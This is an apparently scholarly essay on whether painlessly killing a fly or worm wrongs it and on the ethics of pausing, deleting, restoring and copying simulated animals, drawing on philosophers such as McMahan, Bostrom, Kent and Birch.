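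## Whether painlessly killing a simple animal wrongs it

Suppose that a fly feels, and that it enjoys sugar and dislikes heat. It could be a living fly or a far better simulation than any that exists today. Someone kills it in its sleep, so quickly that it feels no pain or fear, and no other creature misses it. If the killing wrongs the fly, it must be because of something about the future the fly loses, since the fly doesn't experience the killing.

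### Having to want a future

Michael Tooley, in *Abortion and Infanticide*, argued in 1972 that a being has a right to life only if it is able to want to go on living. His argument has four steps:

1. A being has a right to something only if it is capable of wanting it.
2. A right to life is a right to go on existing as a subject of experiences.
3. A being can want that only if it has the idea of a lasting subject of experiences and believes that it is one.
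4. So a being without that idea has no right to life.

Tooley supports the first step by pointing out that you don't violate someone's right to a possession if you destroy it at their request. For the second, he imagines a technology that replaces all of a person's memories, beliefs and character traits, which would destroy the person but leave the body alive. The third step depends on the claim that to want something is to want some statement to be true, and that nobody can want this without understanding the statement.

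The argument doesn't permit killing people in their sleep, because a sleeping person still has the idea that she continues to exist over time. A fly probably never had that idea, even though it keeps track of which way it is facing, because doing so is much simpler than thinking that it could exist tomorrow.

Newborn babies don't have the idea either, and Tooley accepted that they have no right to life. Most people think this shows that the argument is flawed, and its first step looks the weakest. Tooley discusses a child who inherits an estate but is too young to want one. He is inclined to say that the child has no right to it yet but will have one later. That works for the estate because the child will be there later to claim it, but a baby who dies won't be there to claim a right to life.

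In *Taking Life*, a chapter of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) reaches a similar view of simple animals from preference utilitarianism, which tells us to satisfy the preferences of everyone we affect as fully as possible. An animal that can't see itself as existing over time falls asleep expecting nothing of the next day and wakes without knowing that it existed before. It has no preferences about its future, so killing it instantly and painlessly goes against none of them. Singer still gives such animals' pain the same weight as similar pain in anyone else, and he thinks that killing a happy one removes pleasure from the world.

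### What a fleeing fly wants

A fly that jumps away from a swatter doesn't thereby show that it prefers to go on living, because the jump would look the same if the fly wanted only to escape the dark thing growing larger.

To tell these desires apart, we need cases where what alarms a fly differs from what would kill it. In the experiment with the dark paddle, flies fled from something that never touched them. Many household baits work because insects eat a slow poison mixed with sugar. People make both mistakes too, but a person who learns that a drink contains poison will refuse it however good it tastes, because she wants to be alive next week. An insect can learn to avoid a bait that tastes bitter or makes it ill, but this only requires disliking those sensations. There is no good evidence that a fly gives up something it likes in order to be alive later.

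Death doesn't frustrate an aversion. Ben Bradley's *Is Death Bad for a Cow?* describes a bedridden woman who is tired of living and wants nothing except painkillers. Painkillers would end her pain, but so would death. In the same way, a fly that wants only to be rid of the looming shadow gets what it wants if it dies instantly.

Flies move towards things as well as away from them. In a comment published with Singer's chapter, the philosopher Lori Gruen imagines a cow that sets off for greener grass and dies painlessly on the way. The cow needed to stay alive to get the grass. Gruen concludes that any desire that takes time to satisfy gives an animal an interest in living, even if the animal has no idea of life or death. In a reply published by the National Humanities Center (2011), Singer accepted that animals differ by degrees in how well they can anticipate the future, and that our judgements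 about killing should reflect this.

A fly may have an interest of this kind. The hungry flies that left their food when the shadow passed came back after several seconds. If they wanted the food all that time, killing them on the way back would have frustrated a desire. But that desire lasts only seconds or minutes, so killing a fly just before it reached the food would wrong it while killing it just after its meal would not, and it is hard to believe that the timing matters so much.

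Bradley thinks we should count the desires a being would have had if it had lived, as well as those it has when it dies. If the woman who is tired of living would have found new things to care about within a few days, and would have got them, her death is a misfortune for her even though she doesn't want those things yet. Similarly, the sleeping fly would have woken up hungry and enjoyed eating, so death can be a misfortune for it even if it has no desires about its future.

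### What death takes away

Thomas Nagel's 1970 essay *Death* defends the deprivation account, the view that death is bad for a being because it deprives the being of the good life it would otherwise have had. Some people object that nothing can be bad for us if we never notice it. Nagel answered with the example of an intelligent man whom a brain injury reduces to the condition of a contented baby. He argued that something terrible has happened to the man even though the man doesn't mind. Someone who doubts that death is bad for a fly can reply that this man, unlike a fly, once had ambitions to lose.

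Bradley states the account as a comparison between two totals:

loss = W<sub>lives</sub> − W<sub>dies</sub>.

W is how good the being's whole life is for it. If the fly would have had twenty more pleasant days, W would have been higher, so death is bad for it whether or not it could think about the future. If a spider was about to catch it anyway, killing it deprives it of only a few minutes. In *Well-being and death*, Bradley (2009) holds that pleasure is what makes a life go well, and on that view death can deprive any animal that can feel pleasure of something good.

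Showing that death is bad for an animal doesn't show that killing it is wrong. Bradley points out that death could be bad for a cow even if cows had no moral status, in which case the badness wouldn't matter morally. Someone who thinks that feeling gives an animal moral status will take what a fly loses by dying seriously, but may still think the loss too small to outweigh much.

### Whether good moments add up

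Velleman (1991), in *Well-Being and Time*, denies that a simple animal has a lifetime total of well-being to compare. He distinguishes how well off someone is at a given moment from how well their life goes as a whole, which depends partly on how the events in it are connected. A couple who work through their difficulties and end up happy may have better lives than if they had divorced and been equally happy with other people, because their earlier efforts led to that happiness.

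Velleman assumes that a cow can't think of itself as existing over time, so it can care about how it is doing now but not about any sequence of moments. He also holds that nothing can be good in itself for a being that can't care about it. It follows that no sequence of moments is better for a cow than another, and that its life as a whole has no value for it. Death therefore can't lower the value of the cow's life as a whole, and there is no moment at which a dead cow is badly off.

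Velleman argues that we can't simply add up an animal's good moments ourselves, because doing so takes for granted how much two good moments are worth compared with one. A second egg roll is usually worth less to a diner than the first, and we can't tell from a cow's outlook whether a second good hour is also worth less to the cow. His argument surely applies to flies too if it works for cows.

Bradley imagines two futures for a cow, one in which somebody tortures it until it dies and one in which it is happy and free. Velleman's view implies that neither future is better for the cow, which Bradley thinks can't be right. He suggests that a being may need to be able to care about a whole only when the value belongs to the whole itself rather than to its parts, as in a story of redemption. A happy class of children is good because each child is happy, even if no child can care about the class.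 Likewise, a happy week could be good for a cow because each day of it is.

Velleman can say that torture is bad for the cow at every moment it continues, which is reason enough not to torture it. But he has to explain why the cow's future good moments are no reason to let it live. In a note, he imagines someone who is semiconscious and inactive from birth to death, and grants that a life with so little story would be only as good as the sum of its moments. He could say that this person has the capacity to care about a whole life, but it is hard to see how a capacity that is never used could make moments add up. A fly's life has no story either, so Velleman is probably right that the order of its good moments doesn't matter to it, but he is probably wrong that their number doesn't matter to it.

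Someone could go further and claim that there is no lasting fly, only a series of momentary ones, so death takes nothing from any of them. This would also mean that no fly exists long enough to finish a meal. Bradley mentions such a view about cows and sets it aside.

### McMahan's discount for a weak connection

The deprivation account, on which death is worse the more good life it takes, awkwardly implies that the worst time to die is immediately after beginning to exist. McMahan (2015), in *The Comparative Badness for Animals of Suffering and Death*, finds it hard to believe that dying just after conception is a greater misfortune than dying at twenty. He proposes that the badness of death depends on how much good life the being loses and how strongly its present mind is connected, by such things as memories, desires and intentions, to the mind it would have had when enjoying that life.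 Together these determine its time-relative interest in living.

McMahan doesn't say how much weight each factor has. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply the value of each future day, v, by the strength of the connection with that day, c, which runs from 0 for none to 1 for complete:

interest = c<sub>1</sub>v<sub>1</sub> + c<sub>2</sub>v<sub>2</sub> + c<sub>3</sub>v<sub>3</sub> + …

Suppose a fly has twenty good days left, each worth 1 unit. Its connection with tomorrow is one half, with the day after one quarter, and so on, halving each day. All these numbers are made up. On the plain deprivation account, death costs the fly 20 units. Its time-relative interest is

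½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … ≈ 1 unit,

which is a twentieth as much.

The two accounts also differ on how much a fly's age matters. By the plain count, a fly with forty good days left loses 40 units and a fly with three loses 3. The time-relative figures are about 1 and 0.9, because nearly all of the interest comes from the next few days, so it would hardly matter whether someone killed a fly early or late in its adult life. But if the connection fell by only a tenth each day, twenty good days would be worth 7.9 units, so the result depends heavily on how strongly a fly's mind stays connected over time.

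McMahan's account does not discount pain that the fly feels now. If an hour on a hot surface harms the fly by 2 units, the hour is twice as bad for it as a painless death, which harms it by 1 unit after the discount. Without the discount, the death would be ten times as bad as the hour. The account could therefore explain why many people object to hurting animals but not to killing them painlessly.

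It isn't clear what mentally connects a fly on one day with the same fly on the next. Flies can learn to avoid a smell that means trouble, but this may be only a lasting change in the brain, not a memory of anything. A callus is also a lasting effect of past events, and we don't count it as a mental connection. McMahan suspects that only the simplest animals have no mental connection at all to themselves beyond the immediate future.

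McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, suggests that continuing to have the same mind matters somewhat, even without memories. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Bernard Williams in which you learn that over the next hour someone will erase all your beliefs, memories and character traits while your brain stays conscious, and will then torture your body. It seems rational to fear the torture. If so, a fly that remembers nothing might still have a very small stake in its own future.

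The discount causes trouble when the future contains suffering. Suppose the fly would have three good days worth 1 unit each, followed by a terrible day worth −10. Without the discount, its future is worth −7, and it would be better off dying now. But if the connection halves each day, the good days are worth 0.875 in total and the terrible day only −0.625, so the fly seems to have an interest in living on.

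McMahan recognises this problem. His solution starts from the common view that expecting someone's life to be miserable is a reason not to create them, but expecting it to be happy is not a reason to create them. He thinks that when an unconnected animal goes on living, it is much as if a new animal came into existence. If we apply the common view to animals, the fly's terrible day counts in full, and it is better for the fly to die before that day. But an unconnected animal's good days then give us no reason to keep it alive, though they can still make up for its bad ones. McMahan also considers a weaker version in which good days do give us some reason to keep the animal alive.

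None of this excuses someone who plans to injure a fly next week, because the fly will still be alive then and will have a full-strength interest in not being hurt.

### Whether another fly makes up for it

Replaceability is the claim that painlessly killing a being is no loss if another with an equally good life takes its place. Singer finds the idea in an 1896 essay by Leslie Stephen, who defends eating bacon by arguing that there would be far fewer pigs without the demand for it.

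On the total view, we should make the sum of happiness as large as possible, even by creating new happy beings. This view can justify killing a fly with twenty good days left if that makes room for a fly that will have forty, because the total rises by twenty good days. On the prior-existence view, we should consider only beings that already exist or will exist whatever we do, so the new fly's pleasure doesn't make up for what the first fly loses.

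Singer thinks animals with no sense of themselves over time may well be replaceable. If someone killed them in their sleep and created others in their place, he says, it would be no different from their perspective than falling asleep and waking up. A person who wants to go on living is not replaceable in this way, because somebody else's birth doesn't satisfy that wish.

The argument covers only killings that lead to a replacement, so it doesn't usually apply to swatting a fly, and it doesn't apply to just closing a simulation window. Singer notes that if creating happy life is good, as the argument assumes, it is presumably good for the planet to hold as many happy beings as it can, and there is room for more mice than people. There is room for even more flies. He adds that humans with equally simple minds would also be replaceable, such as a clone bred to supply organs, with a mind that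 never develops beyond an infant's.

The philosopher Tatjana Višak, in *Killing Happy Animals* (2013), objects that coming into existence doesn't benefit anyone, because someone who never existed couldn't have missed out. The first fly has lost something, but the second wouldn't have been worse off if it had never existed. She thinks utilitarians should aim to make individuals better off rather than to maximize the amount of well-being in the world. McMahan objects that such views seem to give us no reason, apart from the effects on others, not to create an animal whose whole life would be misery.

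Singer argues that we have to consider beings who might never exist. He uses a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which one pregnant woman could cure her fetus of a disabling condition by taking a pill. Another woman could avoid the same condition by waiting three months to conceive, though she would then have a different child. If the first doesn't take the pill and the second doesn't wait, they seem to have acted equally wrongly, even though the second woman's child could never have existed without the condition.

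McMahan replies that the same number of people exist whatever these women do, whereas replacement means creating someone in place of a person who already exists. He compares saving a twenty-year-old who will live to eighty with creating a person who will live to sixty. Each adds sixty years of life, but it is hard to believe that we have equally strong reasons to do each.

He still accepts a limited kind of replaceability. He thinks we have some reason to create a happy being, but a stronger reason to respect the interests of one who already exists. If existing interests count ten times as much, the fly's interest of 1 unit counts as 10, while a new fly with twenty good days counts as 20, so the replacement is justified.

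A person is much harder to replace. Someone with forty good years left has 14,600 days. At 1 unit a day and an average connection of 0.8, her interest is 11,680 units, which counts tenfold, as 116,800. One new person with eighty good years counts as only 29,200, but five would count as 146,000. McMahan sees that large enough numbers could outweigh anyone's interest, so he adds a moral constraint against killing, which is strong for people and weaker for animals with simpler minds.

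### Rights that a replacement can't buy off

Tom Regan thought utilitarians were wrong to treat animals as containers for pleasure. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he argued that every "subject of a life" has an equal value of its own, which nobody may destroy merely to produce more happiness elsewhere. Nobody thinks a happy life makes it permissible to kill and eat a person painlessly, and according to the lecture notes *Jamieson on (pp. 127-131)*, Regan held that an animal's right to life is as strict as a human's.

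A fly is probably not a subject of a life. Regan's description of one includes beliefs, desires, memory, emotions and a sense of the future, and he was confident that it fitted normal mammals at least a year old. He thought that being a subject of a life was enough for having rights but might not be necessary. A fly could therefore have a right to life on his view, but he gives no clear reason to think it does.

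Christine Korsgaard requires less for an animal to matter. She thinks that animals matter for their own sake because things can go well or badly from their own point of view, so a fly seems to qualify if it feels. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that whatever is good must be good *for* some creature. If a new fly replaces a dead one, its enjoyment is good for the new fly and does not compensate the dead one.

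A strict right to life for every fly would make ordinary life almost impossible, since people can't harvest wheat or drive on a summer evening without killing insects. A rights theorist could say that killing on purpose is worse than killing as a side effect. That would allow the driving, but not swatting a fly because it is annoying. A rights theorist could also say that the right is weaker in simpler animals, as McMahan says of his constraint. A modest benefit might then justify killing a fly, though killing one for no reason would still wrong it.

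### When the life ahead is bad

Suppose each of the fly's twenty remaining days would be worth −1. On the deprivation account, an early death spares it 20 units of suffering and so benefits it.

Tooley's argument gives no reason to keep such a fly alive, and Singer would count its suffering as a reason to kill it, whether or not another fly replaces it. On McMahan's combined view, all 20 units count in favour of ending its life, even though its interest in twenty good days would have been only 1 unit. Regan accepted euthanasia for animals in severe pain that nobody can relieve, because death is then in their interest. Korsgaard's view seems to allow the same, because the killing is for the animal's sake.

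Velleman's view has the strangest result, because it implies that death can't help a suffering fly any more than it can harm a happy one. On his view, no sequence of moments is better for a fly than another. He could say that each moment of pain is a reason to end the fly's life, but then each moment of pleasure should be a reason to spare it.

Even if death is better for the fly than twenty days of suffering, it may still be worse than the other options. If the surface is too hot, someone can cool it and give the fly twenty good days instead of none. Whoever runs a simulated fly can usually change its conditions as easily as they can end it.

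Most of these accounts give similar results for a worm and a fly, but the amounts are smaller for the worm. Suppose a worm that feels has ten good days left, each worth 0.1 units. Worms in the smell experiments remembered for up to 24 hours, so suppose its connection is 0.1 with tomorrow and zero with later days. If killed, it loses 1 unit by the plain count and 0.01 by the time-relative count. The table assumes that both animals feel and the killing is painless.

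| Account | Fly with good days ahead | Worm with good days ahead | Either animal with bad days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tooley | Probably no right to life | No right to life | Killing violates no right |
| Singer | Replaceable, unless it anticipates the future enough to matter | Replaceable | Killing prevents suffering |
| Deprivation (Nagel, Bradley) | Loses all its good days: 20 units | Loses all its good days: 1 unit | Death benefits it |
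| Velleman | Loses nothing | Loses nothing | Gains nothing |
| McMahan | Loses about 1 unit, and a new fly could make up for it | Loses about 0.01 units, and a new worm could make up for it | Better to end its life |
| Regan | Right to life doubtful | Right to life very doubtful | Killing allowed if nobody can relieve severe pain |
| Korsgaard | Killing seems to wrong it, and a new fly can't make up for that | Same as the fly | Killing seems allowed for its own sake |

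## Pausing, deleting, restoring and copying a simulated animal

Unlike a dead fly, a stopped program can carry on a year later from the instant it stopped. A run is one continuous execution of a simulation from a starting state. A snapshot is a saved record of a run's complete state, which someone can use to resume or copy the run. For the fly brain that Shiu and colleagues modelled, a snapshot needs little more than two numbers for each of 127,400 neurons and a list of the signals still travelling between them, which together take up about as much storage as a digital photograph.

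Suppose a simulated fly feels and is enjoying its life. As in the earlier example, it has twenty good days ahead, worth 1 unit each, and its mental connection with the future halves every day. The table shows what it would lose in five cases.

| What happens to the run | Desire account | Deprivation account | Time-relative account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone pauses it, keeps the snapshot and later resumes it | Delays what the fly wants | Nothing | Nothing |
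| Someone deletes it and has no snapshot | Frustrates what the fly wants just then | 20 units | About 1 unit |
| Someone restores it to a minute earlier | Frustrates only desires that arose during the minute | Nothing, or 20 units if the restored fly is a different fly | Very little |
| Someone deletes one of two identical runs | Same as deletion, unless the twin's success counts as the fly's own | 20 units, unless the twin's days count as the fly's own | About 1 unit, unless the twin's future counts as the fly's own |
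| A game resets it every few seconds | Frustrates any desire that takes longer than that | Nothing if it is the same fly and the seconds are good, or 20 units per reset if each reset makes a new fly | Very little per reset |

### Pausing and deleting

The program calculates each state from the one before, so the fly's next state is the same whether the computer calculates it now or next year. The fly therefore can't notice a pause. Pausing stops any pain at once, but the pain continues as soon as someone resumes the run.

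Cato Unbound's *Don't Let the Robots Distract You* (2018) asks whether the owner of a computer commits murder by shutting down a program that is a person, and whether it matters if he saves the program first but never runs it again. If he never runs it again, the program loses as much as if he had deleted it. When he pauses it, the loss is still only possible. A snapshot that nobody intends to use reduces the expected loss very little, because the program will probably not be resumed. If there is a 30% chance that someone will resume the simulated fly, its expected loss on the deprivation account is 0.7 × 20 = 14 units.

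Deletion isn't always final either. A program that receives no outside input does the same thing every time it starts from the same state, so anyone who has a deleted run's starting state, including the settings of its random-number generator, can recreate the run. If a user fed or startled the fly, recreating the run would also require a record of every click. The fly would go through everything a second time, including anything that hurt.

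The figure of 20 units also depends on the program otherwise running for twenty days. If the user would have closed the window an hour later anyway, the fly loses only that hour, or about 0.04 units. But she decides how long the program runs, so her plan to close it doesn't completely excuse her, just as a farmer's plan to kill a hen tomorrow doesn't make killing her today harmless.

### Going back to an earlier moment

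In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI* (2026), Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious robot who backs up her mind every year. She dies in a parachuting accident in August and comes back a week later in a new body, restored from her March backup. To her it feels as if she fell asleep in March and woke in August. Losing five months seems rather like amnesia. If her last backup were from age five, restoring it would be much more like death. Schwitzgebel asks whether death might therefore be a matter of degree.

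That is hard to fit with the deprivation account, which compares two possible lives of one being and so depends on whether the restored fly is the same fly. If it is, it loses nothing by going back a minute. If it isn't, the first fly has lost all twenty days, and going back a minute has deprived it of as much as deletion would have.

The restored fly is arguably a different one. Schwitzgebel points out that if someone had started the March copy of Shriya in a second body straight away, it would have lived its own life. The accident case differs only in the delay. Similarly, if someone had started the fly's snapshot while the first fly was still running, there would have been two flies, and stopping the first would have ended that fly.

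Derek Parfit would have said we don't need to settle which fly is which. He imagined a machine that destroys a person and builds two exact replicas elsewhere. He thought the person would be neither replica, but that this would be about as good as ordinary survival, because both replicas would have the psychological continuity with her that matters. The time-relative account treats the restored fly similarly. The fly keeps everything except what it learned in the lost minute. If losing that minute weakened its connection with each later day by 1%, its stake in the future would fall from about 1 unit to 0.99. This is more believable than 0 or 20. But McMahan also thinks it matters that the same mind continues, and it isn't clear what counts as the same mind in a program.

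Deleting a backup can do harm even while the original is running. Schwitzgebel thinks deleting Shriya's backup would wrong her by putting her at risk, even if she never needed it. For a fly with a 5% chance of crashing, a backup that someone would restore is worth up to 5% of the harm the crash would do, which is 1 unit on the deprivation account and 0.05 on the time-relative account.

A game that resets the fly every five seconds resets it 720 times an hour. If each reset ended one fly and started another, the loss would be 14,400 units an hour, whereas the time-relative loss is tiny because each reset erases at most five seconds of memory. What happens during those five seconds matters more. By the alarm formula in the section on insects, a fly takes 7 seconds to return to its food after a shadow passes. A fly repeatedly reset to the moment of the shadow would therefore spend the whole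 hour alarmed and never eat, while one repeatedly reset to a sip of sugar would have a pleasant hour. The deprivation account adds up good moments, so it implies that nothing is wrong with twenty days of the same sip. A person in such a loop could never carry out their plans, but a fly probably has no plans that take more than a few minutes.

### Whether two identical runs contain twice the experience

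Suppose two computers run the same fly in the same virtual world from the same starting state. If neither makes errors, the two runs stay identical. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, asks whether there are two streams of experience or only one. He calls the two-stream view Duplication and the one-stream view Unification.

He argues for Duplication by describing what would follow if Unification were true. Copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so there would be no objection to copying it on that ground. He adds that the universe may be infinite, in which case every possible state of a human brain almost certainly exists somewhere already. Under Unification, nothing we did could then cause any pain or pleasure. Your own experience would also depend on events in distant galaxies. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that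 had never occurred anywhere else, and stop two minutes later, when it entered one that had.

Duplication is probably right. The first two arguments rely on unwelcome consequences, but the truth about experience might be unwelcome. The last is stronger, because it is hard to see how a brain in another galaxy could stop your pain without affecting your brain. A functionalist might reply that an experience is a pattern, and that the same pattern in two places is still one pattern. But two orchestras playing the same symphony give two performances, and a pain seems more like a performance than a score.

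To find out when one experience becomes two, Bostrom imagines an engineer who splits every wire and component of a running computer lengthways with a thin insulating sheet. Before she inserts the sheet, current can flow around a blockage in the top half through the bottom half. Afterwards, each half works alone and would respond separately if given different inputs. Bostrom thinks this independence creates the second experience, and that doubling each small part but rejoining the signals after every step would not be enough.

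In a 2016 talk, *Can computers become conscious?*, Aaronson asks whether a computer that runs a program three times and takes a majority vote to correct errors produces three consciousnesses. Bostrom's account helps with this puzzle, since it implies that the answer should depend on how often the computer votes. If it votes after every step, there would be one consciousness, but if it votes once a day, there could be three between votes.

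Bostrom also argues that the amount of experience need not be a whole number. Suppose each part of a computer has only a 99% chance of giving the right output, and a whole run happens to come out perfectly. He sees no natural point between reliable parts and random ones at which experience would vanish, so he suggests that a lucky run might contain, say, 0.85 of an experience. There would be less experience without it feeling any fainter, just as there is less pain when one person has a headache than when two do. Joe's experience could fade in this way without him being wrong about how things look to him. Ordinary computers are so reliable that this hardly affects a simulated fly.

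The total harm from repeating a painful run depends on whether Duplication or Unification is true. If five minutes on a hot surface harms the fly by 2 units, a researcher who runs those minutes ten times to check a result causes 20 units of harm under Duplication and 2 under Unification. Playing back a recording of the fly's voltages only copies old numbers to the screen. On a functionalist view, this adds no pain because the states in a recording don't depend on one another.

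If two happy flies run in step, deleting one run loses nothing under Unification, but under Duplication it halves the future pleasure, from 40 units to 20. The remaining fly doesn't make up for the loss, because it was going to live anyway.

Under Duplication, nothing passes from the deleted fly's run to its twin's. This counts against the view that the deleted fly loses nothing because its twin will have exactly the future it would have had. If you were about to die, it would be little comfort that a stranger on another planet matched you exactly. The two flies also stop matching as soon as somebody feeds only one of them.

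### What another copy is worth

Someone can accept that copies have their own experiences and still doubt that additional identical lives add much value. Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, imagines that Alice is dying at 21 and scientists scan her brain to continue her life on a sealed computer, where it affects nobody outside. They could run her life *N* times, or scan *N* dying people and run each life once. If each life is worth *V*, both plans are worth *NV*, and copying Alice is probably cheaper.

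Kent has a persistent intuition that creating a billion identical Alices would be less good than creating a billion different people. He calls the view that repeated lives are worth less replication inferiority, and the view that they add nothing replication futility. He finds no good reason to care whether the lives run at the same time or one after another. He also recognizes that the usual explanation for diminishing value doesn't apply. People grow tired of oranges when they eat many of them, but no Alice knows about the others, so she can't grow tired of the repetition.

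If exact repeats are worth nothing, near repeats are worth almost nothing, because briefly changing the shade of a spot in Alice's vision during one run can't turn a worthless repeat into a fully valuable life. Kent also asks whether one worker ant's life is really very different from another's, or one flatworm's from another's. Anyone who thinks a thousand similar simulated flies are worth little more than one should be prepared to say the same about living flies.

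Kent's intuition is about good lives, and it seems much weaker for bad ones. Hardly anyone would say that torturing a billion identical Alices is no worse than torturing one. Someone who values variety can agree that it is worse, because preferring different good lives doesn't require ignoring repeated pain. They could delete a happy duplicate fly with few qualms and still count the pain of every rerun in full.

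### Whether a backup makes deletion harmless

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) argues that killing is wrong because of what everyone else loses. He opposes any irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts or perspectives, except possibly by their owner, and thinks it is worse when what is lost is valuable and hard to replace. He therefore thinks deleting the last copy of an emulated person should count as murder. If other copies exist, deletion is "at worst like property damage", because someone can restore the person from a backup. He sees it as a great advantage that nobody has to know whether the emulation is conscious to apply this view.

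A backup makes deletion much less serious, provided that somebody restores it, but it doesn't make suffering harmless. Suppose a researcher leaves a simulated fly on a hot surface for an hour and then restores a snapshot from before the hour began. Nothing irreplaceable is lost and the fly remembers nothing, but it was in pain for an hour. Few people would accept an operation under a drug that erased the memory of the pain without relieving it. A fly can't volunteer for such an experiment, and Sandberg told Live Science that it is an open question whether a human emulation could ethically volunteer for a painful or even lethal one if a backup would replace the suffering copy.

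Aaronson could add a separate rule against causing pain, but people would have to judge whether the fly feels in order to apply it, and that is the question he hoped to avoid.

His view also has trouble explaining what is wrong with killing. If only one person were left alive, killing her would deprive society of nothing, but it would still wrong her. Ten minutes of one run of a simulated fly contain almost no knowledge that anyone would miss. The view gives a much stronger reason to keep the last copy of an unusual digital organism, even if it feels nothing.

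### Whether shutting down a simulation kills anyone

The physicist Markus Müller reaches a more extreme conclusion. Physics usually starts with a world and works out what observers in it will see. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, starts with an observer's present state, a string of zeros and ones that represents everything the observer perceives and remembers. If *x* is the present state, then

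P(y|x)

is the chance that *y* comes next. Roughly speaking, it is higher the more simply a computer program could produce *y* from *x*. The physical world is a pattern that emerges from these chances.

Strings are abstract objects, like numbers, so nobody can create or destroy one. Müller concludes that shutting down a simulation doesn't kill the observer in it. His example is a simulated guinea pig happily eating cabbage, who may be about to undergo a painful medical procedure. In a closed simulation, which takes in no information from outside, he thinks even torturing her raises no ethical problem. Her chance of suffering depends on the mathematics of the simulated world, which is the same whether or not anyone runs the program. Running it is therefore like watching a documentary about a war. If people intervene in the simulation, their choices affect her chance of suffering, and torturing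 her is then really wrong.

Müller's theory applies to living observers as well as simulated ones. In the theory, an observer hit by a meteorite dies in other people's world, but his own sequence of states continues somehow, perhaps with most of his memory gone. By the same reasoning, swatting a living fly doesn't end its sequence of states. Someone who finds that hard to believe has little reason to accept the same claim about a simulated fly. Müller presents the theory as incomplete.

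The line between closed and open simulations is also in an odd place. If a researcher presses a button every ten seconds to heat the floor under a simulated fly, the simulation is open. If she writes the same schedule into the program beforehand, the simulation is closed, but the fly goes through exactly the same thing. Müller allows that the line is gradual, so he could say that such regular presses hardly open the simulation, but then a researcher could avoid doing wrong by torturing the fly on a regular schedule.

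### Whether anything copyable can have moral status

Taylor Belrose, a former AI interpretability researcher, argues in *AIs are not people* (2026) that software can never be conscious or have moral status, because people can copy it, reset it and repeat it endlessly. Belrose contrasts this with living things, which gather and forget experience irreversibly and cannot be paused or backed up. The essay is about AI, but its argument would also apply to a simulated fly, which is also software.

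Laboratories can pause some living animals by freezing them. Many young roundworms frozen in liquid nitrogen resume growing when thawed years later. Their ability to survive this isn't evidence that they can't feel. Forgetting isn't evidence of an inability to feel either, because a person with amnesia so severe that every few minutes seem like the first can still be in pain.

Being able to copy a simulated animal doesn't show that it can't feel. If someone invented a machine that could perfectly copy any living fly, a fly on the other side of the world would be unchanged, so the invention couldn't have taken away its feelings. Nor would a simulated fly begin to feel because its owner had lost access to its backups.

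Belrose's best reply is that copying is only a sign of the real difference, which is that an abstract program fully controls a computer while an organism organises itself. This argument is more serious, but it is close to the one biological naturalists make and no longer depends on the ability to copy. Belrose also points out that a counterfeit banknote can look exactly like a real one and differ only in its history. But a banknote's history matters because whoever issued it determines whether it is genuine, and pain doesn't have to be issued by anyone to be real.

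Aaronson suggests a physical reason why copying might matter. Quantum mechanics rules out perfect copies of an unknown quantum state. He raises the possibility that a conscious being has to amplify tiny physical events that nobody has recorded since the early universe, in which case nothing that people can copy perfectly would be conscious. To support this, researchers would have to show that brains depend on such events in a way that no copy could reproduce, and that experience depends on them too.

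### Whose life a generic model continues

Running Shiu and colleagues' model doesn't continue the life of a particular fly. If it did, deleting it might seem worse. The model's wiring map came from one female fly, now dead, but the model leaves out her hunger, what she was doing and most of what she had learned, so her mental connection with it is close to zero. A simulated worm is even less plausibly the continuation of one animal, because researchers pieced together the worm's 1986 wiring map from several.

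Kent warns that science could still discover facts about identity that nobody has thought of. Before genetics, people could reasonably have believed that being a child's father meant only acting as one and being accepted as one. But only a very surprising discovery about identity could connect a dead fly with a program that has none of her memories.

If a model of this kind felt, a single run would be the best candidate for an individual fly. Two people who open the same web page start with the same fly, but once they feed it at different times, they have two flies with different histories. The file on the server survives when they close their windows, but it contains no record of what happened in either run. Opening the page again starts another fly, so a user who wanted the earlier one back would have to save a snapshot before closing the window.

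## What to do while it is uncertain whether a simulation feels

A user deciding whether to save a snapshot needs a rule she can use before philosophers agree on whether the fly feels. Philosophers have proposed several, which differ in how much evidence of feeling they require before people must consider a being's welfare, and in how much people must then do for it.

### Treating the copy like the original

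The simplest rule, which Sandberg proposed in 2014, is to assume that any emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and treat it accordingly (quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*). He told Live Science that he didn't expect people to agree on whether software can suffer, or to find an easy way to prove it, so his approach was "better safe than sorry".

The rule is easy to apply to emulated mice because people already have standards for treating mice. People have hardly any standards for treating flies, so an emulated fly would get no more protection than a real one. The rule also covers only emulations. Today's fly models copy the wiring but leave out much of what neurons do, and it isn't clear what the rule requires for such a loose likeness.

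### Proportionate precautions

In *The Edge of Sentience*, Birch (2024) starts from a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering. He calls suffering gratuitous if the activity that causes it is indefensible or if people take precautions that are too weak for the risk. He thinks people are reckless or negligent if they don't consider precautions before making decisions that might cause a sentience candidate to suffer.

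He would have bodies such as citizens' panels decide which precautions are proportionate. They would ask whether a proposed measure is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary and consistent with how society handles similar risks.

Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, suggests asking whether something is a sentience candidate, an investigation priority or neither, instead of whether it is sentient. An investigation priority doesn't yet have enough evidence behind it to be a candidate, but further research could plausibly make it one. Birch counts adult insects as candidates, but insect larvae and nematode worms such as *C. elegans* only as investigation priorities.

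He warns that emulated animals could become sentient without seeming very intelligent. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI—Not for the Reasons You Think*, he said that emulating an animal's nervous system is the most obvious route to sentient AI, and mentioned OpenWorm. He also worries that people might create a sentient program by accident and not realise it until long afterwards.

If the evidence doesn't make a living worm a sentience candidate, a program doesn't become one just by copying the worm. A faithful emulation of a fly would be a stronger candidate. The flies in today's video games probably don't qualify, because Birch's definition also requires enough evidence to identify what might harm the being. Even if the Doom fly could feel, we wouldn't know whether its punishment signal felt bad, good or like nothing at all.

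Birch wants regulators to act before there is a clear case. Under his run-ahead principle, rules should go further than today's technology requires and allow for where it might credibly lead. He therefore proposes a licence for companies whose work creates even a small risk of producing an artificial sentience candidate. To get a licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice that included openness about its work.

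### Giving some weight to any serious chance

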